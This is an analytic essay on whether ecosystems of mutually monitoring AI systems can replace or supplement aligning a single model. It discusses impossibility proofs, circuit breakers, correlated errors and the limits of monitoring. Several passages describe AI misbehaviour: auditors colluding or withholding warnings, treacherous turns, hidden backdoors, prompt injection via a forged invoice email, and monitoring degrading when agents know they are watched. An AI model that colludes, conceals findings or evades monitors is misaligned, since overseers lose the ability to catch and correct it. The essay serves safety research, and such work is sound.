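# Ecosystems of AI systems that regulate one another, compared with a single perfectly aligned model

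## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

An AI ecosystem is a population of many AI systems that have different makers, training or goals and that interact without a single controller. Some researchers propose relying on such ecosystems for safety, with the systems checking and restraining one another so that people need not depend on any one of them being faultless. The usual alternative is to make one model so reliable that it needs no monitoring.

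Suppose a company runs a thousand AI agents. Some write its software, some answer its customers, and some pay invoices and order parts. The company also runs a few dozen AIs that only monitor these agents. The monitors read the agents' messages and records, and they can suspend any agent until a person has investigated. A forged email leads an invoice agent to start paying a supplier that does not exist. A monitor checks the payment against the company's purchase orders, finds no match and suspends the agent within a second.

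The watching AI could have failed that night. It might have accepted the forged email too, or noticed the fraud and raised no alarm. It might also have suspended four hundred agents that were doing nothing wrong, which would have stopped the company's business until morning.

A regulatory AI is an AI whose job is to watch, restrain, correct or stop other AIs. A monitor is a regulatory AI that checks another system's behaviour and raises an alarm if it finds a problem. The reason to give this work to machines is mostly speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets in which AI agents trade with one another, points out that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. People often cannot oversee them in real time, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

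### Models, agents and alignment

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It is built on an artificial neural network, a very large set of numbers that fix the strength of the connections between simple units. Developers don't write these numbers by hand but produce them through training, which Holden Karnofsky describes in his Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. The network starts in a random state, tries a task and receives a signal about how well it did. The training process then adjusts the connections so that whatever worked becomes more likely. After enough rounds the network is good at the task, but its developers mostly cannot tell from the numbers why it gives one answer rather than another. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps. For example, it might search for a document, run code or send a payment, then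 choose its next step based on the result.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as the challenge of designing AI systems that act in keeping with human values and intentions as the systems grow more powerful and autonomous. Misalignment is a gap between what people intended and what a system does or aims at, and it need not involve malice. An agent that deletes failing tests because it was told to make all the tests pass is misaligned in a small way.

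Developers now try to align one model at a time, chiefly through training. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, summarises the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the first model further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because human judgements are slow to collect, some developers have an AI make some of them, using a written statement of values called a constitution. Some developers grade the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

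Karnofsky gives several reasons why this may fall short. When the people judging a model's answers are confused or misinformed, they reward wrong answers and can unintentionally train the model to deceive them. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a good imitation of good behaviour looks the same from outside. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years while he hid his doping. How an AI behaves under supervision is also weak evidence of how it will behave once it has the chance to take control. Perfect alignment would remove these worries, because it means that a system is guaranteed to act as people intend in every situation, including untested ones.

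### Three forms of the ecosystem

Writers who favour many AIs over a single perfectly aligned one describe at least three different arrangements, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

In the loosest arrangement, diverse AIs compete without an appointed regulator. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, whose senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London, call this "agentic neurodivergence" when the AIs' goals are orthogonal (unrelated to one another) or overlap only in part. They use the term "managed misalignment" for accepting these differences and using them as a check. According to King's College London's summary, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), no single system may dominate, and when one starts to behave harmfully the others can counterbalance it. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic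 AI as a contingent solution* (2026), rules out a central orchestrator because it would be one more agent. The researchers use "misalignment" broadly, to include both an AI that ranks ecosystems above people and an AI with arbitrary goals. They hope that misaligned but non-hostile systems will neutralise hostile ones.

Competition alone may not restrain AI agents, because it rewards winning whether or not the winner is safe. Tomašev and colleagues explain that rigorous safety checks take computing power and time, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one unless the market pays extra for safety. They suggest safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more, but concede that the problem remains hard because it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

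In a more demanding arrangement, every AI monitors the others. David Brin, a novelist trained as a physicist, proposes this in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He wants AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity tied to a piece of hardware. An AI that detected and reported another's bad behaviour would earn a reward, perhaps more memory or processing power. People and AIs would refuse to do business with any system whose identity they could not verify. Brin's main argument is that the scheme could keep working as AIs become cleverer, because the AIs doing the monitoring would improve too. In the company of a thousand agents, the software agents and the invoice agents would all be rewarded for reporting on one another. This would also reward false accusations unless somebody checked each report. Brin calls for "some form of due process"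 but does not say what form it would take.

In the third arrangement, which the imagined company uses, specialised regulatory AIs have the power to stop others. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to halt any agent safely, and they think automated systems may need some of that power because they can react at superhuman speed. They also propose circuit breakers, automatic measures that slow or halt activity when warning signs cross a threshold. These signs might include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or a single group seizing most of the computing resources. The response would begin locally, with higher costs or rate limits for particular agents, and could go as far as a pause on all non-essential activity. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious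 or negligent.

Specialisation is meant to discourage AIs from withholding what they find, as well as to make them more efficient. Karnofsky imagines AIs whose training rewards them only for finding and patching security holes. A general-purpose system with unintended aims might keep a hole secret in case it became useful later. A specialist that reports nothing scores badly, and scores even worse if several specialists each have to find holes that the others missed. He would also reward an auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading, while rewarding the audited system for the high rating.

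This last arrangement is also the closest to the immune system, a comparison many advocates draw. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for investment in defensive AI that would work as a "digital immune system", recognising threats and stopping them before people notice them. Real immune systems also contain regulatory T cells, which suppress other immune cells to keep them from harming the body.

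### Four claims for the evidence to test

The case for an ecosystem breaks down into four claims. Each could be true while the next is false.

1. Nobody can guarantee that a single model is safe. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that full alignment is impossible for any sufficiently general AI. If the proof is sound it covers the regulatory AIs as well, so an ecosystem cannot supply the missing guarantee. It can at best make serious harm less likely. Nor does the absence of a guarantee tell anyone how often a well-trained model will in fact go wrong.

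2. Different systems fail on different cases. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues state that the probability of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that their objectives are orthogonal. The arithmetic is simple when failures are independent. If each of three monitors misses one attack in ten, all three together miss one in a thousand. If the three are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, they still miss one in ten. This is correlated failure: several systems going wrong on the same cases, so that adding more of them helps less. Tomašev and colleagues attach the same condition to their own layers of defence, which they expect to be robust if the ways they fail are largely uncorrelated.

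3. The systems will act against one another when they need to. A monitor that detects a fraud and raises no alarm is worth nothing. Collusion is cooperation between systems that are meant to check one another, against the interests of the people they serve. Karnofsky's worry is that an auditor with unintended aims of its own might achieve them best by not warning humans about the worst problems it finds. Collusion does not require a plot, either. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, only by observing the market.

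4. People can restrain the regulators. An AI that can suspend a thousand agents can do great damage through a false alarm, which is a defence acting against something harmless. The medical counterpart is autoimmunity, the damage done when a defence attacks what it should protect. Tomašev and colleagues want procedures for restarting an agent after an unwarranted halt. They also want independent bodies to supply the AIs that judge other agents' work, with strict performance tests and protection against manipulation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty: each new layer of control is another system with the same limits, so no finite stack of controllers yields a guarantee. Putting one more AI on top moves the problem up a level.

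Diversity may help with both shared errors and collusion, since, as Karnofsky notes, AIs that differ enough from one another should find it harder to coordinate. Commercial incentives partly favor similarity, however. Tomašev and colleagues observe that agents may be copies of a single base model, and they count this as an advantage because copies coordinate easily and are less likely to work at cross purposes. Using copies makes it easier for a company to get a thousand agents to cooperate, but if the company wants some of them to catch the others' mistakes, it has a reason to buy those from another supplier.

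Large groups of AIs also bring dangers that a single model does not. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that aligning each agent does not guarantee that the group is aligned, because agents delegate to one another and combine their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues take this possibility furthest in their patchwork AGI hypothesis. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that people can routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has that ability alone. Tests of individual agents would not detect it. Tomašev and colleagues still think that a system of many agents may prove easier to govern than one powerful model, because overseers would have to regulate visible transactions between agents rather than align an opaque process inside a single model. That advantage depends on the transactions staying visible and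 on overseers being able to interpret them.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than language models. Foresight Institute's blog post *Mind Children* names the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same title as the earliest influential statement of it. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, imagined fully automated corporations with laws built into their software. "Police" clauses would lead lawful corporations to suppress outlaws together, by withholding services or by force, and anti-trust rules would limit collusion and split overgrown firms into competitors. Brin argued for rival machine minds that hold one another to account. The Foresight post records an early objection from the writer Michael Anissimov, who doubted that AIs would care about an invitation to join a society unless they had been built to. The post replied that the benefits of membership would leave them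 no other rational choice. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very advanced capabilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services than from one all-purpose agent. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, complained that nearly everyone still pictured AI as a corporate slave, a spreading blob or a single all-powerful machine. The recent technical papers all appeared within about a year: the preprint from Zenil's group in May 2025, the two papers on agent markets in September and December, and the journal version of the group's argument in April 2026.

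### An addition to alignment or a replacement for it

Most proponents want the ecosystem in addition to work on individual models. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent and every component to be individually aligned as a condition of entry to the market. Karnofsky lists "AI checks and balances" as one of three hopes, along with learning to read what goes on inside a network and building AIs with deliberately limited abilities.

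Others come closer to proposing a replacement for alignment. King's College London presents the Zenil group's idea as something to pursue "rather than trying to eliminate misalignment". In the preprint itself, the group is a little milder and objects to focusing solely on alignment. Brin, the most categorical, expects very capable AIs to evade any ethical code built into them, much as powerful humans have evaded laws. He calls rivalry the only thing that could possibly work, but admits that he does not know whether it will.

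The stronger version needs much more evidence. A layer of regulatory AIs is worth adding if it catches some failures that training missed and does not cause more harm through false alarms than it prevents. As a replacement, the layer has to work even when the systems it regulates are badly misaligned, and the regulatory AIs are themselves models that somebody had to train.

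## Proofs that no capable AI can be guaranteed to be aligned

The case for an ecosystem rests partly on a proof that Zenil's group offers against perfect alignment. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* relies on that proof, and PNAS Nexus accepted the paper after peer review in December 2025.

The argument's premise is that general intelligence requires computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can. No outside procedure can answer every question about what universal systems will do, so the group concludes that none can certify such a system as aligned in every case, and that adding a controller repeats the problem.

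### Halting, Rice's theorem and incompleteness

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which is which in every case. Suppose somebody had written a function called `halts` that always returned the right answer. Then anyone could write this:

```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

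The new function, `contrary`, takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If `halts` returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns "no", `contrary` stops at once. When `contrary` runs on its own text, whichever answer `halts` returns is therefore wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

The same difficulty affects safety. Suppose someone adds a few lines of code to the imagined company's invoice agent. Between payments, the new code searches the positive whole numbers for *a*, *b*, *c* and an exponent *n* greater than 2 such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. If it finds a match, the agent sends the company's whole balance to a stranger. Otherwise, the agent keeps paying invoices correctly. This agent is safe only if no such numbers exist. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the 1630s that there are none, and mathematicians took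 more than 350 years to prove him right.

A programmer could replace the search with any other computation and have the agent empty the account when that computation finishes. A test that worked for all such agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result. No single test can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to alignment, on the grounds that safety is a matter of what a system does. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, some of which a computer can easily check, such as whether the description of a machine has at most 100 states.

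A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check each step of a proof. In his incompleteness theorem of 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, this means that some AIs are safe although the verifier's system cannot prove it. A verifier must either miss some safe AIs or issue some false certificates.

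A verifier that fails to recognize some safe AIs can still be very useful. If it certifies an agent only when it finds a proof of safety, the company can refuse every uncertified agent. The company will then turn away some safe agents, but it won't admit an unsafe one, provided that the axioms are sound and the proof covers the right property.

### Testing the argument step by step

Zenil's group assumes, but does not prove, that general intelligence requires universality, which it calls "presumably necessary". The group contrasts this with Presburger arithmetic, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A computer can determine whether any statement in it is true, so a system confined to it would be predictable but far too limited for general intelligence.

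Every real computer, however, falls somewhere between Presburger arithmetic and an ideal universal machine, because strict universality needs unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory and no new input must either finish or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. Anyone who waited long enough could find out which. The wait would usually be impractically long, since even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For real machines, the obstacle is therefore the time and computation that checking requires, rather than strict undecidability.

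*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that certifying a system across open-ended conditions is "generally infeasible", partly because checking programs against formal specifications quickly becomes too hard to compute. This claim is weaker than a claim of impossibility, but it applies to real computers. It also allows for exceptions, since a system designed to be easy to check may take much less computation to verify than a typical one.

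Universality also doesn't make every program unpredictable. The programming language Python is universal, but a one-line Python program that prints "hello" is predictable. A general AI is more like the language than like that program, because its users can give it almost any task, but its developers can still limit what it can do with the results.

In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that incompleteness makes a universal AI's behaviour unpredictable, because the AI will meet true statements that it cannot prove and must then fall back on rules of thumb or outside data. But an agent deciding whether to pay an invoice is unlikely to run into an unprovable statement of arithmetic. If it did, it could leave the invoice unpaid and ask a person. Even behaviour that is unpredictable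 in detail can stay within firm limits. For example, a strong chess program's next move is hard to guess, but it is guaranteed to be legal if the software accepts only legal moves.

The supplement's formal proof shows that no general test can determine whether an agent converges. An agent converges if its output for every input settles to a stable answer as training or adaptation changes the agent. The proof constructs an agent that internally simulates a given Turing machine, an idealised computer. The agent's outputs settle to a constant if the machine halts and keep changing if it never does. A general test for convergence would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

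This works for the special agents, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent" (LLM means large language model), which doesn't follow. They have shown that no single test gives the right answer for every agent in a class that includes the special ones, but it may still be possible to prove whether a particular agent is safe. For example, no general method settles all programs like the Fermat search, but mathematicians did settle that one, and with it the safety of the invoice agent that contained it.

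Convergence is also a poor stand-in for alignment, because an agent that gives the same harmful answer every time has converged perfectly, while a helpful one might vary its answers for good reasons. Developers also commonly fix a model's parameters before release, so much of the change described in the proof has already stopped, although an agent may still accumulate notes and files. The invoice agent example avoids the problem with convergence because its undecidable question is whether the agent will empty the account, and Rice's theorem covers many other kinds of harm in the same way. So a modest version of the group's theorem still holds, namely that no procedure can correctly sort all possible universal AIs into safe and unsafe.

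Developers do not have to sort all possible AIs, though, because they choose which ones to build. In principle, they could start from components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, which would yield an endless supply of systems with a guaranteed property. They could also stop every computation after a fixed number of steps to guarantee that it halts, though an agent can do plenty of harm before then. Developers currently make language models by training them, which provides no proof about the resulting network. That is a serious practical problem, but nothing in computability theory requires developers to make AI this way.

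### Adding a controller

The supplement's argument against stacking controllers is only two sentences long. It uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems to claim that whatever constrains the AI is also an incomplete system.

This assumes that the controller has to be as general as the system it controls. Suppose the company's payment software holds a list of approved accounts and a daily limit, and rejects any request that breaks either rule. The software might be only a few dozen lines long, and an engineer could prove that it never sends money to an unlisted account, as long as the computer runs the code as written and nobody tampers with the list. The proof would hold whatever the invoice agent requests, so for this one property the hierarchy of control needs only one layer.

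Such a gate enforces only the rules that somebody has written down. It would stop a payment to a supplier that isn't on the list, but it would let through an approved supplier's bill for goods that nobody ordered. A few dozen lines of code can't check whether the company really owes a payment, and checking whether an AI acts as people intend in every situation is much harder. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls this misspecification and says that reward models, collected human preferences and written principles all move the alignment problem into the specification. Even a flawless proof would show only that the AI meets the specification.

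Regulatory AIs are most useful for the cases that simple gates cannot handle. A monitor that compares a bill with the purchase orders, the delivery records and the tone of an email has to be fairly general itself, so the group's point about controllers applies to it too, and no one can expect to prove that it will always judge correctly.

### What the theorem implies about harm

The group sometimes claims more than that alignment cannot be guaranteed. The supplement's proof ends with the claim that steering an AI is "equally impossible" for the same reason. But Zenil told King's College London that the group had also demonstrated that agents can influence other agents without central control, and the journal article offers "some degree of soft controllability". These claims are consistent only if "impossible" applies to guaranteed steering and not to steering that usually works.

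Zenil has since made a more modest claim, which the mathematics supports much better. In an interview for the psychology news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment problem*), he called perfect, once-and-for-all alignment "too strong an ideal" and said that the result does not make AI safety hopeless.

An AI that is not guaranteed to be aligned might do something harmful every day or only once in a trillion decisions. According to the journal article, AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm humanity, and the primary risk is human misuse. The group is thus using "inevitable misalignment" for something that need not be frequent or dangerous.

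Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *Bounded Alignment* (2025). He compares general AI with animals and people, the only general intelligences that already exist. He argues that a useful general agent needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning throughout its life, and that these same abilities would let it deceive, disobey and cause harm. Its designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet, and what it learns may gradually erode its original values. He expects such an agent to act, at best, like a well-behaved person or a trained animal, in ways that are "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects.

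The comparison with people makes it plausible that perfection is too much to ask, but it doesn't prove that perfection is impossible, because an agent can be able to deceive without being disposed to. Minai's standard also leaves "almost always" undefined. If a thousand agents each make a thousand decisions a day, and one decision in a million is unacceptable, the company averages one unacceptable decision a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the decision sends a rude email or empties a bank account. Still, people can measure how well a system meets Minai's standard, and can use the standard to measure how much safety regulatory AIs add.

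### An ecosystem is also a computation

Rice's theorem covers ecosystems as well as single models, because a group of computers cannot compute anything that one computer could not. One computer can imitate any number of others by running a step of each in turn and passing messages between them. The imagined company's thousand agents and few dozen monitors are therefore equivalent to one large program that takes emails and human instructions as input. Whether the ecosystem will ever allow a disaster is a question about what that program does, so no general test can answer it for all ecosystems.

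Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues come close to saying this in their preprint. They hope that diversity will slow any convergence among the agents, and add that whether the agents will ever converge cannot be proved either. Undecidability does not support their separate claim that the risk falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

Yet the preprint concludes that the same proof covers alignment between AIs, and that this ensures people can counteract a harmful AI, alone or with other AIs as partners. The reasoning seems to be that if nobody can force AIs to align with people, nobody can force them to align with one another either, so they cannot be relied on to unite. But this doesn't guarantee that they will stay divided. An undecidable question can have either answer in any particular case, so the AIs in a real ecosystem might stay divided for a long time, or they might soon agree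 on something terrible.

The theorem therefore favors neither one model nor many. Neither can meet the standard of perfect alignment, so the comparison depends on how often and how badly each fails. Ecosystems could still do better. Parts of an ecosystem might also be easier to reason about, because its designers can put simple, provable gates between its members, such as a limit on how much any agent may spend, although a company can put the same gates around a single model.

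### Yampolskiy's case against monitoring

Regulatory AIs mostly work by monitoring other AIs, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2024) argues in *On monitorability of AI* that nobody can monitor an advanced AI accurately enough to predict certain capabilities before they appear. His formal definition of monitorability is demanding, since it requires accurately predicting, from any given input, the advanced capabilities that the system might go on to display.

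The monitor that caught the forged invoice compared one payment with the purchase orders and found a mismatch. It did not predict what the agent would become able to do, so by that definition it was not doing what Yampolskiy considers infeasible. His arguments are a bigger problem for predicting whether the next model will be dangerous than for stopping a bad act while it is happening.

One reply is that his arguments depend on who monitors the AI. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, from a project that wants AIs to monitor one another, states that the central assumption behind his theorems is a human monitor with a fixed limit on mental capacity. Supporters of the reply reconsider each argument with an AI as the monitor. By their count, roughly a third depend on human limitations and no longer apply. Others become weaker, and the rest still hold in principle, although an AI could cope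 better with the problems they describe.

AI monitors are supposed to remove the objections about human speed, reaction time and understanding. They do help with speed, although they still take some time. *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes a project that aims to detect and neutralise dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a fast agent to make many payments. The problem of understanding is harder to remove. When a monitor suspends four hundred agents, somebody has to work out whether it was right. If people can't follow the agents' behaviour, they may not be able to follow the monitor's reasons either, and they will have to trust it.

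Supporters expect three other difficulties to shrink: the gap in ability between the monitor and the monitored system, the opacity of neural networks, and the number of systems to watch. They argue that designers can control the gap between two AIs, whereas the gap between an AI and a person is fixed. Designers do have that control, but a monitor much weaker than the agents may miss what they are doing, and one as strong as the agents needs monitoring too. Yampolskiy warns that monitoring software could itself become uncontrollable.

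The supporters predict improvements of several orders of magnitude but have not measured any. The existing measurements look less encouraging. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. They found that automated classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context, and that fixed rules either let such attacks through or blocked legitimate requests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also reports evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being watched. Replacing the human observer with an AI does not remove either problem.

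One of the remaining arguments concerns emergence, the appearance of abilities that nobody predicted. Supporters of AI ecosystems respond by relying on speed instead of prediction, because people might need months to notice a new ability, while another AI might notice the change in behaviour almost at once. That is a reasonable response when harm builds up slowly or when people can undo it, as a bank sometimes can by recovering a payment. It is weaker when the harm can't be undone, such as when an agent has published instructions for a weapon.

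Another argument rests on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to learn the outcome of some systems is to run every step. Supporters of monitoring reply that an AI monitor could run the steps about as fast as the agent does. But a monitor running at the agent's speed would compute each action only as the agent takes it. To give a warning, the monitor would have to run faster and also simulate whatever the agent is about to encounter, including other agents and people.

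The remaining arguments involve concealment. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger, and cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Supporters of AI ecosystems accept that AI monitors cannot find such a backdoor in advance, but hope they will notice odd behaviour once the trigger arrives. This could work if the behaviour looks odd and the monitor does not have the same backdoor. Neither the backdoor proof nor Turing's proof that there is no general test for halting assumes that a human does the checking. The claim that a human monitor is the central assumption is therefore wrong about the most rigorous results, and supporters concede this in their own list of surviving arguments.

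*Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* also proposes, more radically, that since people cannot in principle impose control on AIs, standards of good behaviour should emerge among the AIs instead of coming from people. The impossibility results do not support this proposal. If nobody can guarantee that an AI will keep to a human standard, nobody can guarantee that a society of AIs will develop a good standard or keep to it. The monitors might efficiently enforce a standard of their own that allows the forged invoice to be paid.

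## When many systems are safer than one: probability and shared errors

Zenil's group claims that the risk of all agents turning harmful together falls exponentially, but this assumes that the agents are independent and have orthogonal objectives. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write in their preprint that "irreducibility arguments" can demonstrate the benefit of diversity, and they repeat this in the supplement to the journal article, without deriving it in either. In the main text of *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, they leave this claim out and make the milder one that diversity reduces the risk of any one system dominating.

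### One bad agent among five

Suppose a forged email asking for a payment reaches five of the imagined company's agents, and each has a 10% chance of acting on it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five act on it is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). A sixth agent would reduce the chance that all of them act on it to one in a million. As long as failures stay independent, this chance falls exponentially with the number of agents.

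But the company loses money if even one agent pays. The chance that at least one of the five pays is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single agent. A sixth agent raises it to 47%. So when each agent can do serious damage alone, a larger group is more dangerous than a smaller one, unless the sound agents can stop the bad one.

An undated blog post, *"Redundant" AI alignment*, models this condition. Each AI has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution, and some chance of trying to escape control. The others stop it if their joint strength exceeds its own. If they cannot cooperate, only the strongest of them counts. Catastrophe then depends on whether the most capable AI tries to escape, and adding more AIs doesn't help unless more capable AIs are also more trustworthy. If their strengths simply add up, more AIs almost always help. In the post's main version, which lies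 between these two, the AIs can cooperate but their joint strength is less than the sum of their individual strengths, and the errant AI usually has an advantage because it can choose when to act.

The results depend heavily on how equal the AIs are in capability. The post assumes that an AI has, on average, a 5% chance of going wrong. With fairly equal AIs, a group of 200 kept the risk of catastrophe to about 1% or less in nearly all the simulated scenarios. A group of ten kept it below 15% in 95% of scenarios, but a single AI would do about as well under the same assumption. After a long period of compounding improvement, a few AIs were far stronger than the rest, and risks above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 AIs. The model also assumes that the AIs' capabilities are independent and that AIs that go wrong never work together.

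### Common causes

Agents can have orthogonal, or unrelated, goals without failing independently. For example, an agent that pays invoices and one that answers customers have unrelated goals, but if both run on the same base model, the same planted instruction may cause both to fail. Agents with unrelated goals may also seek the same resources, such as money or computing power.

Suppose that 5% of forged emails exploit a weakness that all five agents share, so that all five act on them. Each agent's overall failure rate stays at 10% if it also fails independently on about 5.3% of the other emails. All five then fail together 5% of the time, roughly 5,000 times as often as when all their failures were independent. The shared weakness causes nearly all of these joint failures, so adding a hundred more agents with the same weakness would leave the rate at 5%.

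Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the change, because each still fails 10% of the time. The chance that at least one fails drops from 41% to 27.5%, because the failures now tend to happen together. But the company has lost its backup, because when the invoice agent falls for an email, the chance that the other four have fallen for it too is now 50%, up from one in 10,000 when failures were independent.

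Engineers call this common-cause failure, and software engineers encountered it forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and the others all succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests eight versions failed together. If failures were independent, this would happen less than once in 4,000 repetitions of the whole experiment, even if every version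 failed on 1% of the tests, which is more than any of them did.

The students had shared no code, but some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, which is enough to break independence. Suppose two programs never fail on 90% of inputs and each independently fail half the time on the remaining 10%. Each program fails on 5% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent overall, both would fail together on 0.25%. They actually fail together on 2.5%, ten times as often. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits the general result to Eckhardt and Lee. It also cites work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can still make a system usefully more reliable when their failures are correlated. Losing independence therefore weakens the case for an ecosystem without destroying it, to a degree that depends on the size of the correlation.

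### How many alarms it should take

Adding monitors can also add false alarms. Suppose ten independent monitors check every decision the company's agents make. Each monitor catches 60% of bad acts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If a single flag stops an agent, the ten monitors catch 99.99% of bad acts but also stop 9.6% of harmless ones. If stopping an agent takes three flags, the monitors still catch 98.8% of bad acts, and they stop only about 0.01% of harmless ones. Ten mediocre monitors can therefore be much more accurate together than any one of them is alone, provided that their errors are independent.

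If the thousand agents make a million decisions a day, people would have to review about 96,000 false alarms daily under the single-flag rule and about 110 under the three-flag rule. When only one decision in a million is harmful, nearly every alarm is false even under the three-flag rule.

Shared errors remove much of this advantage. Suppose that 20% of bad acts look harmless to all ten monitors, and 0.5% of harmless acts look suspicious to all ten. The monitors' other errors are independent, and each monitor still catches 60% of bad acts and flags 1% of harmless ones.

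| Flags needed to stop an agent | Bad acts caught, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Bad acts caught, partly shared errors | False alarms, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 9.6% | 80% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.01% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 83% | under 0.00001% | 78% | 0.5% |

When the monitors share some of their errors, they all miss the same 20% of bad acts, so no rule can catch more than 80%. Requiring more flags reduces false alarms, but never below 0.5%, or 5,000 a day.

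The best threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Letting either program stop the trains made sense because a red light usually causes only a delay. The company could likewise hold a payment for an hour when a single monitor raises an alarm, but it would want much better evidence before suspending four hundred agents.

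### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Simple agreement between models is a poor measure of shared error. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree at least that often. Researchers therefore look at the cases where models are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to about 12,000. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often when both were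 wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

The same team simulated how this could affect hiring. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With the language models, about 20% got none, because the models tended to reject the same people.

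Models' mistakes may become more alike as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score that is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

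Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is close to what a monitor does. Nine models graded other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and those of a larger model from Meta 67% of the time. Meta's model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%, so a company that used the large Qwen model as its monitor would have trusted the less accurate model.

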